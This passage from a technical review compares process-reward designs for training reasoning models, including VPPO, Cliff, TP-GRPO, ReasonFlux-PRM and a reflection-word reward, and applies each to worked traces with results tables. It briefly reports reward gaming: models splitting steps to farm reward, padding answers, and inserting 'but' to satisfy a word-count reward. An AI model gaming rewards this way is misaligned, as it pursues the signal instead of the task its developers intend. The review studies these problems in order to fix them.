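| Only in right attempts | 32.0 | 22.3 | 90 |

Only the rewards in correct attempts distinguish repaired mistakes. Used alone, they helped on AIME 2024 but not on AIME 2025. The shorter runs make both comparisons uncertain.

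Replacing the judge with the much smaller Qwen3-4B or with Gemma 3 12B barely changed the result. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 49.3% before training to 51.6%, 51.3% and 51.1% with the three judges. He and colleagues conclude that the judge needs to understand a solution but not to solve the problem. This is plausible because a sentence such as "I counted 15 twice" gives the judge most of what it needs. However, different judges would also lead to similar results if the exact labels mattered little.

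Neither the main results nor the appendices report how often the trained models corrected themselves. The appendices compare solutions to two problems. On one, the model trained on outcomes alone wrote 2024 incorrectly in binary and gave a wrong answer, while the TP-GRPO model wrote it correctly the first time, so it had no error there to repair. On the other, the TP-GRPO model does correct a miscount, but one example cannot show that training made such corrections more common.

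### Crediting the sound start of a failed attempt

*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents VPPO, a method that uses a PRM only on attempts with a wrong final answer. Trace A ends with the right answer, so a strict PRM cannot lower its reward. However, the mistake in trace A also gets full credit, as it would under an outcome reward.

When an attempt's answer is wrong, VPPO uses Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B to score each step and treats the first step below 0.8 as the first error. Correct attempts get a reward of 1. In failed attempts, the steps before the first error get 0.5 and the steps from the error onwards get 0. VPPO then subtracts the group's average reward. Suppose a group has eight attempts of equal length, two of them correct, and the steps before the first error make up a third of each failed attempt. The average is 0.375, so after subtraction the correct attempts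 get 0.625, the steps before the first error get 0.125, and the rest of each failed attempt gets −0.375.

The sound opening can still lose credit on an easy problem. If seven of the eight attempts are right, the average rises to about 0.90 and the opening gets −0.40. Liu and colleagues replaced such negative values with zero for Qwen3-4B, the most capable of their three models, but keeping them worked better for the two base models.

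The researchers examined 3,000 failed attempts. According to the PRM, 88% had at least one correct step before the first error, and on average 34% of the steps came before it. They also restarted failed attempts on AIME 2025 from just before the first error. On eight of the 30 problems, at least one continuation succeeded although all 32 original attempts had failed. On one problem, every continuation failed although at least one original attempt had succeeded. However, they sampled 32 continuations from each restart point, up to 1,024 per problem, so some of the extra successes may be due to the larger number of attempts.

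Rewarding the whole opening led the model to split its reasoning into smaller and smaller steps, because a large step with an error near its end earns nothing, while the same text in small steps earns a reward for every step before the error. In one example, the model used 26 numbered steps for a problem that otherwise took four. Liu and colleagues largely stopped this by not rewarding the last part of the opening, which they set to the same number of tokens as the problem statement.

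With this change, VPPO did better than outcome rewards on all three models. The table shows average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks. The table also includes a fairer baseline, a version of GRPO that, like VPPO, does not divide by the standard deviation.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO without the division | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 34.0 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
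| Qwen3-4B, without extended thinking | 42.9 | 43.3 | 44.8 |

VPPO also seems to preserve some variety in the model's approaches. The three models trained with it solved 53.4%, 59.9% and 70.6% of AIME problems at least once in 128 attempts, compared with 49.9%, 53.3% and 68.1% under ordinary GRPO. A model that abandoned every approach that had once failed would be unlikely to improve on this measure.

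### What happens to a repair after the first error

The rule that protects the opening gives no credit for a later repair. In trace D, VPPO would credit step 1 and penalise the double count, its correction and the wrong division equally. Liu and colleagues also prove that learning with their reward can require fewer samples than learning with an outcome reward, roughly in proportion to the number of steps H instead of 2 to the power H. Their proof assumes two choices at each step and a single correct path, so a wrong step can't be repaired.

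The experiments also gave the models little opportunity for repair, since attempts were at most 4,096 tokens long and followed a numbered-step format. The PRM's errors could matter more in longer reasoning. On 1,700 failed solutions from ProcessBench, it found the exact first error in 63.2%, flagged an earlier step in 25.0%, a later one in 7.3% and nothing in 4.5%. An early flag penalises correct steps, though Liu and colleagues consider it harmless because the steps it credits are still right. If the PRM tends to score exploration low, the wrongly penalised steps would often be exploratory ones.

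*Cliff* (Han, Wang et al., 2026) uses a similar cut-off with a general language model as the judge. The judge first solves the problem itself. If its solution is wrong, the group of attempts gets ordinary GRPO advantages. Otherwise, the judge compares each failed attempt with its own solution and marks the first mistake. Tokens from the mistake onwards keep the negative advantage, while earlier tokens start from zero. The method then subtracts the average advantage over all tokens in the group.

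The *Cliff* abstract describes the advantage given to the sound opening of a wrong attempt as positive, but with the settings used in the experiments it is usually slightly negative. For example, in a group with two correct attempts, where all attempts are the same length and the sound opening makes up a third of each wrong one, the opening gets −0.14 and the rest gets −0.72. Han and colleagues avoid a larger reward for the opening because it encouraged longer answers, a problem similar to step-splitting under VPPO. *Cliff* still outperformed GRPO by 7% across 12 combinations of student, teacher and subject.

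They stop judging at the first mistake because, in logic, an implication with a false premise is always true. From this they infer that judging the later reasoning adds little information. This holds for step 3 of trace A, which uses the false total, but not for step 4, which rejects it.

*Cliff* may nevertheless treat some repairs better than this principle implies, because it defines the mistake in two ways. One definition is the first step where the reasoning becomes incorrect, which is step 2 in trace D. The other, in the instructions given to both the human annotators and the teacher, is the first step that leads to the wrong conclusion. In trace D, the double count did not lead to the wrong remainder, because the model had already corrected it. A teacher that followed the second definition strictly would mark step 5 and leave the repair on the favourable side.

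| Method | Step 1, sums | Steps 2 and 3, mistake | Step 4, repair | Step 5, new mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| TP-GRPO | −0.58 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| VPPO | +0.13 | −0.38 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| *Cliff*, first wrong step | −0.14 | −0.72 | −0.72 | −0.72 |
| *Cliff*, first step that led to the wrong answer | −0.14 | −0.14 | −0.14 | −0.72 |

The table applies each method to trace D when two of eight attempts are right. The scales differ, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. None of these methods gives the repair more credit than the mistake it corrects. Error-cessation labels would, provided the judge could recognise a sound repair in an attempt that failed for another reason.

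Such repairs are probably common in long reasoning on hard problems, where most attempts fail. *InT* (2026) also assigns credit inside failed attempts, by locating the steps where they go wrong, and notes that an attempt can contain hundreds of steps. A model might correct several mistakes in one attempt and still fail because it doesn't correct the last one.

### Comparing the thinking with the final response

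Zou and colleagues give each step of the thinking a graded score. Their PRM learns from three scores. The *alignment* score compares numerical representations of a step and the final response to measure how similar they are. The *quality* score comes from GPT-4o, which judges whether the step is logically sound in context. The *coherence* score measures how well the step fits the one before it, compared with steps from unrelated solutions.

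Alignment can mark down an abandoned branch simply because the final response leaves it out. Zou and colleagues recognise this and added the quality score so that useful but complicated thinking would not lose too much. They combine the scores as

step score = Σ wₖ × scoreₖ, where wₖ = exp(scoreₖ) ÷ Σ exp(score)

so the highest of the three has the most weight. Suppose a sensible branch that the model later drops scores 0.2 for alignment, 0.9 for quality and 0.7 for coherence, while a step that survives into the response scores 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7. The combined scores are 0.68 and 0.81. Without the quality score they would be 0.51 and 0.75, so in this invented case the addition cuts the disadvantage of the dropped branch roughly in half.

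Rewarding coherence can also discourage backtracking, because a new approach often has little in common with the step before it. Similarity is a poor test of truth, since "The total is 113" closely resembles "The total is 98", and step 2 of trace A might therefore get a high alignment score although it is the mistake. The formula also assumes that the thinking and the response have the same number of steps and pairs them by position, so a detour would misalign every later pair.

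The PRM also learns a score for the overall strategy. GPT-4o extracts a general plan from the solution, another model tries to solve the problem several times by following that plan, and the score is the share of attempts that succeed. Detours in the solution don't necessarily lower this score, as long as the plan works.

For reinforcement learning, Zou and colleagues average the step scores, add the strategy score and mix the result with the outcome reward:

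reward = (1 − β) × outcome reward + β × PRM score

Every token in the attempt gets the same advantage from this total, so training does not treat a low-scoring repair differently from the rest of the attempt. Attempts with many low-scoring detours still do worse than attempts at the same problem with fewer of them. The table shows the percent accuracy of two 7-billion-parameter models, averaged over 16 runs.

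| Model and reward | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, outcome only | 12.9 | 11.1 | 73.6 | 32.7 |
| Qwen2.5, with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 12.9 | 13.3 | 74.8 | 32.4 |
| Qwen2.5, with their PRM | 16.3 | 17.1 | 77.2 | 34.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, outcome only | 50.2 | 38.3 | 89.6 | 47.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 51.2 | 40.8 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
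| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, with their PRM | 54.6 | 44.2 | 94.8 | 51.6 |

Their PRM gave the best result in every column for both models, which is good evidence that training a PRM on unedited thinking improves its rewards. It does not show that the quality score protects abandoned branches, because the published ablations vary only the strategy score's weight and the weight β.

The benefit also depends on the PRM. Liu and colleagues compared VPPO against the same mixture, probably using Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the only PRM they describe. The mixture's average accuracy was 1.4 to 3.1 points lower than GRPO's across all three models.

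### Rewarding reflective words

A developer can also protect reflection without judging whether any step is right. In *REA-RL*, Deng, Jiao and colleagues (2025) wanted to shorten the reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. A reward for short answers cut its output by 43%, but average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 80.4% to 76.9%. On grade-school problems, the model almost stopped reflecting. The average distance between reflective words grew from 105 tokens to 814, and accuracy fell from 91.7% to 86.0%. On AIME 2024, the distance grew only from 85 tokens to 99, and accuracy did not fall.

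They added a reward based on the density of "wait", "alternatively", "check" and "but", counting words that occur close together as one. If D is the density in a response and D₀.₂ is the density below which the lowest fifth of the training data falls, then

reflection reward = min(0, D ÷ D₀.₂ − 1)

If the threshold is eight reflection words, such as "wait", per 1,000 tokens, a response with four loses 0.5 and a response with none loses 1. Responses with eight or thirty both get zero. The reward therefore discourages responses with little or no reflection, but doesn't encourage the model to add more of these words once it reaches the threshold.

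Deng and colleagues introduced this and, at the same time, changed the length reward so that it no longer favoured short wrong answers. Average accuracy rose to 82.1%, above the original model's, with 28% fewer tokens. The distance between reflective words on grade-school problems was 142 tokens. Both changes probably contributed.

Trace A contains none of the four words, so it would get the full penalty of 1 despite its correction. A model can satisfy this reward by adding "but" to ordinary sentences. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the reward encourages reflection indiscriminately.

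Their other method is more selective. A small model finds the first place in the thinking where the right answer appears and removes everything after it. The model in training then writes a final answer from the shortened thinking, and training uses both versions. If the original has an advantage of a and the shortened version a′, the removed passage gets an extra

−(a′ − a) ÷ 2

compared with the average of the two. The penalty falls on checks made after the right answer has appeared, while all the repairs that led to it remain. In trace A there would be nothing to remove. If shortening turns a right answer into a wrong one, or both versions are wrong, the method keeps only the original.

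This fits *ReasoningFlow*'s finding that checks during the reasoning are more useful than checks of a finished answer. It also depends on hindsight, because the model could not be certain that its answer was right when it first wrote it, and a quick check may have been sensible. Combining the two methods cut token use by 36% and left accuracy at 80.7%, about the same as before training.

### What the designs require

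All of these designs train models on tasks whose final answers can be checked by a program or against a reference solution. TP-GRPO, VPPO and *Cliff* depend on this most, because they treat correct and failed attempts differently. Without a reliable check, a developer would not know which attempts to exempt.

| Design | Extra work during training | Repair in a right attempt | Repair in a failed attempt |
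|---|---|---|---|
| TP-GRPO | Several calls to a prompted judge for each attempt | Full credit | Penalised if the final answer uses it |
| VPPO | A small PRM scores the failed attempts | Full credit | Penalised after the first error |
| *Cliff* | A teacher solves each problem and judges the attempts | Full credit | Penalised after the marked mistake |
| ReasonFlux-PRM's reward | A PRM scores every attempt | Shares the attempt's overall credit | Shares the attempt's overall credit |
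| Reflection reward | Counting words | Helps only if it uses the listed words | Helps only if it uses the listed words |

The designs differ considerably in the computing time they need. VPPO takes about 1.1 times as long per update as GRPO. The reflection reward added no measurable time to an 80-hour run, while the model that shortens answers raised it to 120 hours. TP-GRPO has to divide the solution into steps, find reflections, trace each one to its cause and label the steps between. It processes attempts in large batches to keep processors busy, so the model trains partly on attempts by an older version of itself.

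*Cliff* needs a capable teacher as well as a known answer. On a test of 100 attempts, Qwen3-32B judged 91% of final answers correctly when it had a correct reference solution but only 60% when the reference was wrong. Even with a correct reference, it placed the first mistake within one sentence of the human label in 57% of cases. Misplacing the mistake by more than a sentence could determine whether a one- or two-sentence repair is penalised.

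The designs also score steps in hindsight. TP-GRPO needs the later correction to find the mistake, and ReasonFlux-PRM's alignment score needs the final response. A developer therefore cannot use either to decide which partial solution to continue in a search. This matters less during training, because the attempt is complete before the model receives any reward.

Exempting successful attempts from step penalties is riskier in agent tasks than in mathematics. If an agent emails the wrong people and then completes its task, VPPO's rule would give the email full credit unless a separate penalty applied.

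Agents may also need a reward for continuing to look for evidence. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) describes agents that guess before the evidence supports an answer, and it proposes process rewards based on the agent's beliefs. These rewards are closer to the purpose of exploration than rewards for reflective words, because an agent that writes "let me check" and then guesses has gathered no new evidence.
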